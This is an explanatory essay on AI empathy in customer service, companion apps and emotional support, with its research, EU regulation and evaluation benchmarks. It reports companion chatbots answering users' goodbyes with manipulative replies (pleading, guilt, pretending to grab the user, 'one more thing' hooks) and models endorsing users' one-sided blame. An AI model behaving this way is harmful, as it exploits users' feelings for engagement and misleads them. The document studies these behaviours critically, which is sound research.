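The same researchers have since tested sympathetic replies, including with a live chatbot built on a language model. The University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) describes three experiments in which bots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative feelings. Customers often reacted with reactance, the resentment people feel when something threatens their sense of control or crosses a boundary. They then thought the bot less competent and the service worse, whereas sympathy from a human agent still helped.

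The effect of a bot's sympathy may depend on what the bot is sympathising about. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* reports suggestive laboratory evidence that sympathy over a bad experience with a product makes a bot seem warmer and improves its ratings, while sympathy over the bot's own failure makes it seem less competent. A customer whom the bot has misunderstood three times probably wants the right answer, or a transfer to someone who can give it.

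Paying customers may behave differently from people in experiments. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) reports a field experiment with 282 users of an American travel-planning service built on OpenAI's models. The researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic with some users and expressionless with others, and gave it no instruction about tone with the rest. Both the enthusiastic and expressionless versions sold more subscriptions than the uninstructed one, so it is hard to credit enthusiasm for the increase. Subscription numbers also measure the company's gain, but don't show whether travellers got better trips.

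Companies have a reasonable case for reading customers' emotions. Zendesk says its research found that 67% of customers want AI to adapt its tone to how they feel. Zendesk sells customer-service software, so it has an interest in that finding, but Crolic's experiments support part of the case. If sad customers like a human-like bot and angry ones don't, a company that can tell them apart could serve both better. This would work only if the detector rarely confused the two, and solving the customer's problem would still matter more than finding the right tone.

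Using a bot at all may also make a company look less caring. In three experiments reported in *The Feeling Skills Gap*, people thought a company was less focused on its customers when a voice AI rather than a person handled a problem.

### A distressed customer tries to cancel

Suppose the carer rings a company that delivers ready meals to her mother. She wants to cancel the £60-a-month service because her mother can no longer swallow the meals safely. She is close to tears, and the software correctly flags her as distressed.

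She needs someone to cancel the order, confirm that she won't be charged again, and let her go. A company that wanted shorter calls might do that, but one that wanted to keep subscribers could use the flag to send her to an agent who specialises in changing customers' minds. The agent might see an on-screen note that she is upset, with instructions to show empathy and then offer a pause.

The agent says, "I'm so sorry, you've got such a lot on. Let's not make any big decisions today. I'll pause it for a month so you don't have to think about it." The agent may be sincere, and the carer may be grateful. But a month later the meals and the payments start again, and she has to make the same call.

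The company's figures could make this look like a success, because it has kept a customer and she might well give the agent five stars for kindness. To find the problem, the company would have to count how many callers who asked to cancel had cancelled by the end of the call, and how many had to ring again.

A pause can serve the customer, and a helpful agent would mention one if her mother were in hospital for a fortnight. But this mother cannot eat the meals, so what helps the carer differs from what protects the company's revenue. Batson and Shaw use this kind of situation to infer a motive. A company that put the carer first could use the same flag to shorten the cancellation and waive the notice period.

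Companies already have cruder ways of making it hard to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, mention "confirm-shaming", where customers must click something like "No, I like paying full price" to turn down an offer. Other companies make people confirm by email that they want to delete an account. Emotion detection could also let companies identify customers who are too tired to argue.

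### What companion apps do with a goodbye

Companies that make companion apps have even more reason to delay a user's departure, because the conversation is the product. Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. Many users also signal that they are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of chatbot conversations for 60 farewell phrases and found at least one phrase in 12% to 23% of the conversations. The share was over half among some of the longest conversations.

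The team then tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two team members judged whether the companion's reply to each goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They rated 59% of replies as manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation.

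About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and 13% used language of restraint, such as describing the companion grabbing the user. Calling some of these replies manipulative is debatable, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" The audit also can't show that the companies planned them. Several apps offer huge numbers of characters, many created by users, and a language model can learn clingy dialogue from fiction. But Flourish's result suggests that developers can avoid such replies.

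To see whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The participants then said goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies. After that, participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

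| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads with the user not to abandon it | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

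All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer than the neutral one. Pleading and restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them. The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking longest and didn't make them significantly more likely to say they would quit. Companies might therefore drop pleading and restraint but keep the most effective reply.

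People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The hook made them curious, while several of the other replies angered them, so they wrote back to object. In 250 of the conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

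But even with the hook, people stayed on average only about 80 seconds longer than after the neutral farewell. A neutral farewell also leaves nothing to answer, so a harmless question might have kept people talking too. The participants had only just met Jessie, and the study didn't check whether anyone came back the next day. People may react differently to a companion they have known for months. In earlier research by De Freitas, about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025).

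Time spent is also a poor guide to whether a reply was good for the user. If the carer says goodnight at one in the morning, it might be worth keeping her up another minute to ask, "Before you go, is anyone with your mum tomorrow?" The reply "Before you go, I took a selfie today" would keep her up for the app's benefit. An app that measured only minutes would count both replies as successes.

### When the software listens to the worker

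Software that scores the emotion in a customer's voice can score the agent's too. A manager could use the results for training, but also to rank staff or decide promotions. Call-centre workers already have to sound patient with people who shout at them. Emotion monitoring could add pressure to score well on a system that may classify an agent as angry for speaking loudly to a caller who is hard of hearing.

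There is less evidence on how this affects workers than on how bots affect customers. Workers told Qin's team that they liked the assistant overall but found its redundant or inaccurate output frustrating when they were busy. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas (2025) studied a meal-delivery company that introduced AI for its chat agents. Agents who worked only on chat, especially newer and weaker ones, said they felt better, while those who also worked in other channels felt worse. The study concerns AI assistance in general, so it doesn't show how agents would feel about software that judged their own emotions.

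### What EU law allows

The European Union's AI Act protects workers more than customers. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields links the ban to the imbalance of power in both places, where people may find it hard to refuse.

The law firm Covington (2025) explains that under the European Commission's guidelines the ban doesn't cover customers, so a call centre may use voice software to track callers' emotions. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may also warn a pilot or driver who is getting tired.

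Using webcams or voice software to track call-centre workers' anger is banned. Wiggin describes an exception for systems that a company uses only for training, provided the results don't reach human resources staff in a way that affects assessment or promotion. Workers may find it hard to check that their employer meets this condition.

The rules also depend on what the software analyses. Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the Act's definition covers only emotions or intentions inferred from biometric data, which includes the face, voice, posture and typing style. Software that judged an agent from a transcript alone would therefore seem to fall outside the ban, although its assessment could be just as wrong and just as damaging to the agent's career.

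Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required organisations to tell people, including customers, when they are exposed to emotion recognition, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Amendments that took effect in July postponed some other duties, but not this one. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry. Stephenson Harwood points out that telling people does not make a banned use legal, so an employer can't avoid the workplace ban by putting up a notice. Stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul Weiss.

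If the carer lived in the EU, the meal company would have to tell her that software was analysing her voice. Article 50 wouldn't stop the company from using the result to choose which agent she spoke to. Under the Commission's guidelines, websites may not use AI to trick people into spending money, Foo reports for Reuters in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. But a kindly offer to pause a subscription may not count as a trick. A companion app that answers a typed goodbye with "before you go" would probably fall outside the emotion-recognition rules, because it has analysed only the user's words.

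## Why do people rate AI replies as more empathic and still prefer people?

Sympathy from a bot can annoy a customer who only wants a missing parcel, but people who want comfort usually rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones when they don't know who wrote them. They tend to rate a reply lower if they believe a machine wrote it, and when they can choose who answers, most choose a person. These results are compatible, because a carer could find a chatbot's message kinder than her sister's and still want to hear from her sister.

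### When nobody knows who wrote the reply

John Ayers and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2023. They took 195 questions that verified doctors had answered on AskDocs, a Reddit forum, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Three clinicians judged each pair of answers without knowing the source. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). They also judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

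Later studies mostly agree. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other health staff. The chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them. Both exceptions were in dermatology. In one, the human clinicians used more empathic language overall, but the AI expressed compassion more often.

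Howcroft's team could combine the figures from 13 studies, all using ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4. The standardised difference, the same kind of effect size as in the Paro trial, was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour.

Howcroft and colleagues estimate that AI replies score roughly two points higher than human replies on a ten-point empathy scale. If the scores follow a bell curve and have the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. That is a large advantage, but the human reply would still score higher more than a quarter of the time.

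*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Desmond Ong and colleagues (2026), goes beyond healthcare. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 of its effect sizes favoured AI, with an average Hedges' *g* (a standardised difference, slightly corrected for small samples) of 0.54. On the same assumptions, the AI reply would be rated higher about 65% of the time. A newer medical review, Richter, Buszello and colleagues' *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), found an effect of 1.02, but from only four studies.

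The medical gap may be larger because the human writers were often busy professionals answering a practical question. A doctor who explains a blood test correctly in two lines has done the job, even if the answer scores badly for empathy. But AI replies have also been rated higher than replies from people who were trying to be comforting. In four experiments, 556 people rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*).

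Most of these raters judged replies to somebody else, and people may judge replies differently when they need comfort themselves. But Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation of their own and then rate the reply they received. The AI replies made them feel more heard and better understood than the human replies did.

### The same words under a different name

Researchers can test whether the supposed author matters by keeping the words the same and changing only the label. Rubin, Li and colleagues did this in nine studies with 6,282 people (*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 2025). Participants described an emotional experience and got a reply. Every reply was AI-generated, but some participants were told that a person had written theirs.

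Those participants rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The effect appeared across short and long replies, different delays and different language models. Ratings also fell when participants suspected, without any prompting, that their human correspondent had used AI to help.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin's team had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or concern. People rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labelled as written by AI or by a person, but rated the other two kinds higher when they thought a person had written them. If this holds for the carer, she would value "You sound ashamed of losing your temper" about as much from a machine as from a person, but would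 value "My heart aches for you" less from a machine.

Rubin's design can't show whether the label matters more than the words, because AI wrote all the replies. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, varied both. They used 65 questions from the Ayers study and the original answers from ChatGPT and the doctors. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The label was true for some participants and false for others.

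| Who wrote the answer | Labelled as a doctor's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

On average, the chatbot's answers scored about 1.0 point higher than the doctors' under either label. Labelling an answer as a doctor's added about 0.3 points regardless of who wrote it, so the wording affected ratings roughly three times as much as the label. When both were labelled honestly, the chatbot's answers scored 0.72 points higher than the doctors'. Participants gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers they thought a doctor had written.

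The size of the label effect is somewhat uncertain. Ruben and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or couldn't correctly name the supposed author, which left 978 people who had seen the doctor label and only 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If the groups started at a similar size, the exclusions removed many more people from the chatbot group, and the people left in the two groups may have differed in their views of AI.

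Other research has found a weaker label effect. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people rate advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to any rating. But almost a third of the original participants had forgotten the label, so the team put it on every page of a second experiment, with 500 people. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and of how far the writer seemed to share the friend's feelings from 3.41 to 3.08. Ratings of the writer's understanding and motivation to help did not fall significantly.

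These participants weren't seeking comfort for themselves, whereas Rubin's had just described something that had happened to them. People may care more about who wrote a reply when they need the comfort themselves. Festor and colleagues also suggest that people may be getting used to AI-written text, in which case the penalty could shrink. The evidence for a label effect is good, but the effect seems modest and varies with the situation and how noticeable the label is.

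### Choosing a person anyway

In everyday life, people usually know whether they are writing to a chatbot or a person, and they can often choose between them. Wenger and colleagues therefore let participants choose, and always gave them a reply from the source they picked.

In the first two studies, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to tell their father how much they care about him and learning that he has died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and read and rated the reply. The third study used imagined good and bad events, with human replies chosen for their quality. In the fourth, participants described six of their own experiences and said who should answer each. The researchers then had replies written for up to two of these experiences, and participants rated the replies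 later.

| Study | Human writers | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3 | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4 | A different online participant for each person | 58% | 0.26 |

In every study, people chose humans more often but rated the AI replies higher, on a combined measure of quality in the first study and on empathy in the others. Wenger's team call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

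The preference for people is fairly mild, since participants still picked AI about four times in ten. It also varies between individuals, and in the first and fourth studies around a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

Letting people choose makes the ratings harder to interpret, because participants rated AI replies only in situations where they had chosen AI. Someone might choose AI for a problem at work and a person for a bereavement, and a good reply about work is probably easier to write. People who like AI also supplied more of the AI ratings, although the researchers' main analyses compared each person's ratings of AI replies with that same person's ratings of human replies.

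In a later experiment, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), some participants chatted with the partner they had chosen and others with the one they hadn't. AI's advantage came mainly from people who had chosen AI and got it. Those who had chosen a person but got AI did not rate its empathy significantly higher than people who chatted with a human rated their partner's, though some of their satisfaction ratings were higher. An LLM judge's empathy scores for the AI's replies suggest that the difference came from how participants experienced the replies rather than from what the AI wrote.

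This is an important limit on the claim that AI comforts people better. It can't explain the blind comparisons, in which raters didn't know which replies came from AI. But it suggests that a helpline that replaced its volunteers with a chatbot might not see the improvement that the blind ratings imply, because some callers would not have chosen a chatbot.

Some people will also wait longer to reach a person. Rubin's team offered participants an immediate AI reply or a delayed human one, and many chose to wait. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some were willing to wait days or even weeks. Some chose to wait just for a person to read what they had written. They would get no answer, so the quality of the reply can't explain their choice.

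### Why the AI replies score well

AI replies may seem more empathic partly because they are longer, which can suggest that the writer made more effort. One study in Howcroft's review tested this by comparing answers from plastic surgeons and their colleagues with full and brief answers from ChatGPT. The full answers scored significantly higher than the human ones, but the brief answers did not. This directly supports the length explanation, but the brief answers may still have had an advantage too small for the study to detect, and shortening them may have removed kind phrases as well as extra words.

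Length can't fully explain why people rate AI replies as more empathic. In the first study by Gueorguieva's team, the people with a psychology background wrote 234 words on average, as did GPT-4 Turbo, while the other two models averaged 147 and 166. All three models scored higher for empathy than the people did.

The content of the replies probably matters too. Ruben's team had trained assistants score the medical answers for 13 features on a scale from 1 to 3, without knowing who had written each answer. The chatbot's answers contained more validation than the doctors' (1.81 against 1.19) and more reassurance (1.75 against 1.46). The gap was wider for signs of having listened to the particular patient (2.41 against 1.56), and widest for seeming rushed, where the doctors scored 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. Participants also rated answers with more of the warm, attentive features as more empathic.

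But these features tend to occur together, so the study can't show which of them raised the ratings. Practical suggestions, for example, may make a worried person feel cared for, and the chatbot's answers were more clearly structured and more often encouraged the patient to follow up. Yet in Gueorguieva's first study, 89% of the human replies gave advice, compared with 89% to 99% of the models' replies, so merely including advice is unlikely to explain the models' lead. To separate the effects of comfort and usefulness, researchers could make two copies of a reply, then remove only the validation from one and only the suggestions from the other.

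The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which volunteers on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for improving their messages. Raters often found these messages more empathic than messages people wrote alone. In CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person* (2026), psychology researchers argue that careful use of AI could help people get better at supporting one another.

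Consistency is another plausible reason. A model doesn't get tired, and its replies tend to follow a pattern that people like. Human replies vary more, and the careless ones lower the average. Wenger's results fit this explanation. AI replies scored more than 0.8 points higher than those of ordinary student writers, but only 0.18 points higher than those of human writers selected for quality. The two sets of replies concerned different situations, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it suggests that much of AI's advantage is over average human replies and that the best human replies come close to matching AI's.

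### What a person's reply adds

The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, argues that people value human empathy partly because it takes effort. A friend who stays up to answer the carer gives up time and sleep, which shows her that she matters. A chatbot makes no such sacrifice and would answer anyone in the same way.

Wenger's team asked participants how much effort they thought had gone into each reply. Replies that seemed to take more effort also seemed more empathic, and this link was stronger for human writers. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with a full point more empathy for human replies, but only 0.59 for AI replies. These results support Perry, but in all four studies, participants thought that the AI had made more effort than the people had.

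In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether participants really saw effort in the AI's replies or answered as if the AI were a person. The team also measured perceived effort without changing it, so people may have assumed that a reply they liked had taken work. A better test would give everyone the same human-written reply but tell some that it took two minutes and others that it took half an hour. Until someone does this, the effort explanation has only correlational support.

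Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, doubt that empathy has to demand something of the person giving it to be worth having. They cite an experiment in which people who learned to think of empathy as unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. They argue that the person being hugged would hardly value the hug less on learning that the hugger thought empathy was unlimited.

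Beliefs about motive have better experimental support. Tagesson and Stenseke describe a 2023 study by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who told some participants that an AI had caring motives, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. Participants who expected it to care found it more empathic than the other two groups, and the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated AI. Because the researchers changed the belief directly, this is good evidence that beliefs about an AI's motives affect how empathic it seems, though not evidence about whether the AI had any such motives.

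This could also explain why the AI label most harms replies that express shared feeling or concern. Readers can accept that a machine has worked out what they feel, but many doubt that it feels anything or wants them to be all right. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Festor's team found no significant penalty for motivation to help.

A simpler possibility is that people distrust machines in general. APS Observer's *Teaching* lists this among the explanations Ong's team propose. Ruben's results fit it, since the chatbot label lowered ratings of trust and information quality as well as empathy. Rubin's results fit less well, because general distrust should also have lowered ratings of replies that emphasised understanding. Both causes may contribute, with distrust mattering more for medical advice, where a mistake could be dangerous.

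None of these explanations fully explains why some people waited for a human to read their story even though that person wouldn't reply. They may have wanted someone to know what had happened to them. In the Penn State interview, Daryl Cameron suggests that people might accept less skilful comfort from a close friend because the friend knows them and has chosen to be there.

The choice studies can't test this, because their human writers were strangers. A stranger has no history with the carer and won't ask about her mother next week, so the preference for people might be much stronger if the human were her sister. But her sister won't always be available, and Wenger thinks AI empathy could be most valuable when no person is. Researchers could study both situations by recruiting pairs of friends and having one friend and an AI each reply to the other friend's real problem. In some cases,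 they could offer only the AI's reply or no reply at all.

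## What do empathy ratings and benchmarks miss?

In most comparisons that favour AI replies, someone describes a problem, a model and a person each write one reply, and raters score both straight away. This design is cheap, easy to repeat and a reasonable way to measure perceived empathy. But each part of it misses something that would matter to the exhausted carer.

Raters who judge a single written reply don't see how the chatbot handles what the user says next. If a user types "I can't do this any more" and the chatbot asks what she means, the question is only useful if the chatbot handles her answer well.

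Many studies also use proxy raters, who judge a reply written for somebody else. These raters don't know whether a carer has already tried the respite service a reply recommends, and the advice won't affect them. Without a follow-up, researchers don't learn whether the carer then slept, called the doctor or fell out with a relative.

### Comfort that takes sides

Suppose she writes: "My brother hasn't visited Mum in six weeks. He's selfish and he's doing it to punish me. I'm finished with him." Here are two invented replies.

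The first says, "Of course you're furious. Six weeks, while you do everything! He's being selfish and he knows exactly what this does to you. You deserve better."

The second says: "Of course you're furious. Six weeks of this on your own would wear anyone down. Has he said why he's staying away? Some people can't bear to see a parent change, though that still leaves you with all the work."

Both replies validate her anger. The first also endorses her view of her brother's character and motives, though the chatbot's only information about them is what she has just typed. If she acts on that view, she may lose the one person who could take over for a night.

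Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured this difference using 2,991 Reddit posts, about half of them venting and half asking for advice. They had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once as a close friend, once as a licensed therapist and once with no assigned role. Two LLM judges then scored 8,930 replies for nine behaviours in three groups. Soothing covers validation, calming and praise. Reframing means offering another interpretation, explaining the person's reaction or gently questioning their moral judgement. Endorsing means agreeing with the person about causes or blame, or intensifying the emotion.

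The table shows how much each prompt changed the scores compared with uninstructed replies, in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores). The last column gives lay raters' average helpfulness scores, on a scale of 0 to 4, for a smaller set of 90 replies.

| Prompt | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 |
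| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 |

The friend and therapist prompts both made replies more soothing, but the friend prompt raised endorsement while the therapist prompt lowered it. Replies under the friend prompt agreed with the writer's account of what had caused the problem 13 percentage points more often than those under the therapist prompt. The gap in endorsement was wider for venting posts than for requests for advice. Endorsement was only weakly related to heightened emotion in the reply, so a calm reply could still side with the writer.

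The 94 lay raters judged the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful. They and two clinically trained raters also looked for each behaviour. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 (60%) of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters found, and 86% of the soothing behaviours.

With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The trained raters also agreed only modestly about endorsement, at 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The prompts changed endorsement by fairly small amounts, so the similar helpfulness scores are less surprising than they look. Some raters may also have noticed the endorsement and thought it was deserved. A stronger test would be to show people pairs of replies that differ only in whether they endorse the writer's account.

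Still, someone choosing between these prompts on helpfulness ratings alone wouldn't know that one of them made the model take sides more often. Chi and colleagues didn't establish whether this does harm, since they studied only first replies, used proxy raters and didn't measure what happened to anyone afterwards. Endorsement can also be right, because a user's brother may in fact be selfish.

### Letting the conversation run

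Newer tests fill some of these gaps. *HEART* (2026) had three people and 16 models write the supporter's next message in the same 300 emotional-support dialogues. Raters then compared pairs of messages without knowing who or what had written them. When a model's message was paired with a person's, raters preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties.

The result depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. According to LLM judges, the best human writer won 53% of comparisons, while the replies in the original dataset won 11%. People used a wider mix of strategies, while the models relied more on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. In 20 dialogues where the person seeking help was angry, sceptical or resistant, the models tended to repeat their reassurance. People more often named the tension or set a boundary, and the leading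 models no longer did better than the average person. Twenty dialogues are too few to prove much, but they suggest that tests with cooperative users overstate the models' abilities. Hippocratic AI, which helped develop HEART, has a commercial interest in the ranking, where its own model came second.

HEART gives the writer more context but still scores only the next message. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) lets the conversation continue. A language model plays a person seeking help, based on a scenario and a character description, and adapts to the chatbot's replies. In one scenario, a woman insists she is just tired but mentions in passing that she hasn't eaten for three days, has given her cat away and has cancelled her therapy. An LLM judge reads the whole transcript and scores up to 19 aspects of the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10. These include whether the chatbot spots a crisis, reassesses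 the risk as the conversation develops and suggests help that exists locally.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 8.79, 8.63 and 8.05, but they had different weak points. In one conversation, an older man mentions that his father used to beat him, then changes the subject to the cost of his medicine. GPT-5.5 moved on to the cost of the medicine with him and scored 9. DeepSeek scored 4 because it later brought the beatings up again and suggested that old wounds were reopening. A rater who saw only DeepSeek's message might have found it perceptive.

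Repeating the test changed the results again. Over five runs of the same scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent model overall, yet its scores for offering suitable crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for spotting a crisis in the first test but averaged 9.4 over the five runs. A single conversation can therefore make a model look much safer or more dangerous than it usually is, and a model with a good average can still respond badly to someone in a crisis.

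These results are limited because all the reported conversations were in Mexican Spanish and Chacón Sartori hasn't yet checked whether the simulated users behave like real people in distress.

### Asking the person who wanted help

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) had users rate the chatbot themselves instead of relying on proxy raters. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company each talked to a chatbot at least five times about their own tasks and problems. After each conversation, they rated every reply, then the chatbot's empathy overall. The 695 conversations averaged ten turns.

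Users who rated even one reply as poor gave overall empathy scores about 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. Averaging the ratings of separate replies would understate this effect. The causation may run partly the other way, because someone already unhappy with a conversation may judge each reply more harshly. Users did not rate longer replies higher, although length may help explain why proxy raters favour AI.

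The users' comments show problems that an outside rater could miss. One user who was worried about several projects received seven suggestions and said they were overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and offered three more. An outside rater might have given it credit for apologising and simplifying, but the user called its empathy "superficial". Another user was heartbroken about suing their sister. The chatbot said it couldn't help and recommended talking to a mental health professional or someone they trusted. The user accepted the recommendation but objected to the chatbot opening with a refusal. That reply would have passed a checklist that recorded only whether the chatbot made a referral.

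Suh's team used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the results are weak evidence of how well current chatbots perform. Also, most of the conversations were about work or practical tasks. The method is more valuable than the scores because the judgement comes from the person who knows what they were hoping for.

### What is left without the comfort

A user can also enjoy a reply that doesn't help them. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) calls this goal displacement, in which comforting language replaces the help the person asked for. To test for it, a rater mentally deletes every sentence that only offers support, then checks whether the rest still answers the request.

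Suppose the carer says that she is at breaking point and that applications for a respite place close tomorrow, then asks what to do first. A chatbot replies, "You're carrying so much. Be gentle with yourself tonight. You don't have to solve everything at once." Nothing useful remains once the sympathetic wording is deleted, and she could miss the deadline if she follows the advice. A reply that began with the same first sentence and then told her which part of the form to complete tonight would pass this test.

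Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. In 130 of the scenarios, a practical constraint such as a deadline or an eligibility rule made the obvious comforting answer wrong. The rate of goal displacement ranged from 0% in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 37.7% in the small model Llama 3 8B. It was 17% in GPT-4o, which people often rate highly. Goal displacement seems nearly solved in the newest large models, at least in a first reply.

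Another 35 scenarios tested for the opposite mistake, giving solutions to someone who only wanted comfort. Mistral 7B did this in 41.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 22.9%, although DeepSeek-V3 never displaced a practical goal in the first test. A chatbot that answered every message with an action plan would score perfectly on the first test and terribly on the second, so the two scores shouldn't be averaged.

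Goal displacement is also different from sycophancy. In one set of 80 replies, human raters found sycophancy in 28 and displacement in six, with three showing both. A chatbot can flatter someone's plan and still explain how to carry it out, or comfort them without agreeing with anything and never address what they asked. The counts are small, but they suggest a test for one problem will miss much of the other.

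The results also suggest that training on preferences between replies does more than teach a model to please. The researchers tested successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on scenarios that combined distress with a practical constraint. LLM judges found displacement in 52.3% of replies both before and after training on example answers, but in 13.8% after preference training.

The researchers wrote the scenarios and did the main scoring, so their own views may have influenced the results, but two outside raters agreed closely with them on a sample of 191 replies. A reply that passes the deletion test contains relevant help, but that help may still be wrong.

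### Can a model do the judging?

Clinicians can't read thousands of replies every time a company updates its chatbot, so researchers increasingly rely on LLM judges. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues tested how reliable these judges are in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). Three experts, hundreds of lay people and three models assessed 200 text conversations using 21 questions from four scoring schemes. For example, they judged whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more or dismissed their feelings.

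On the same agreement scale, the typical pair of experts reached 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 with the experts, while lay people reached 0.33. The lay raters also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations with replies that the experts considered dismissive, at least one lay rater thought the supporter had validated the person's feelings or shown understanding.

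The model did best on features that are easy to see in the text. Its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more, but only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed that person's feelings. Pairs of experts agreed at 0.35 to 0.51 on dismissal. An LLM judge could therefore be reliable overall and still miss dismissive replies, which are among the most likely to hurt someone.

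Agreement with experts also doesn't show how the recipient felt. One of the four datasets included ratings from the people who had received the replies. On six of the nine questions they answered, lay raters agreed with them more than the experts did, with typical agreement of 0.33 for lay raters and 0.11 for experts. Kumar's team suggest that recipients and lay raters may both be too generous. That is plausible, but the experts may also have missed what people found comforting, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. It makes sense to rely on experts to identify what a reply does and on recipients to report how it felt.

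The SENSE-7 results show how hard it is to infer a recipient's experience from a transcript. GPT-4o sorted conversations into five levels of empathy and matched the users' own ratings 49% of the time. A program that always answered "very good" would have matched 47% of the time, because users gave that rating so often. The accuracy figure is therefore almost no evidence that GPT-4o could infer what users felt, although it ranked the conversations somewhat better than chance.

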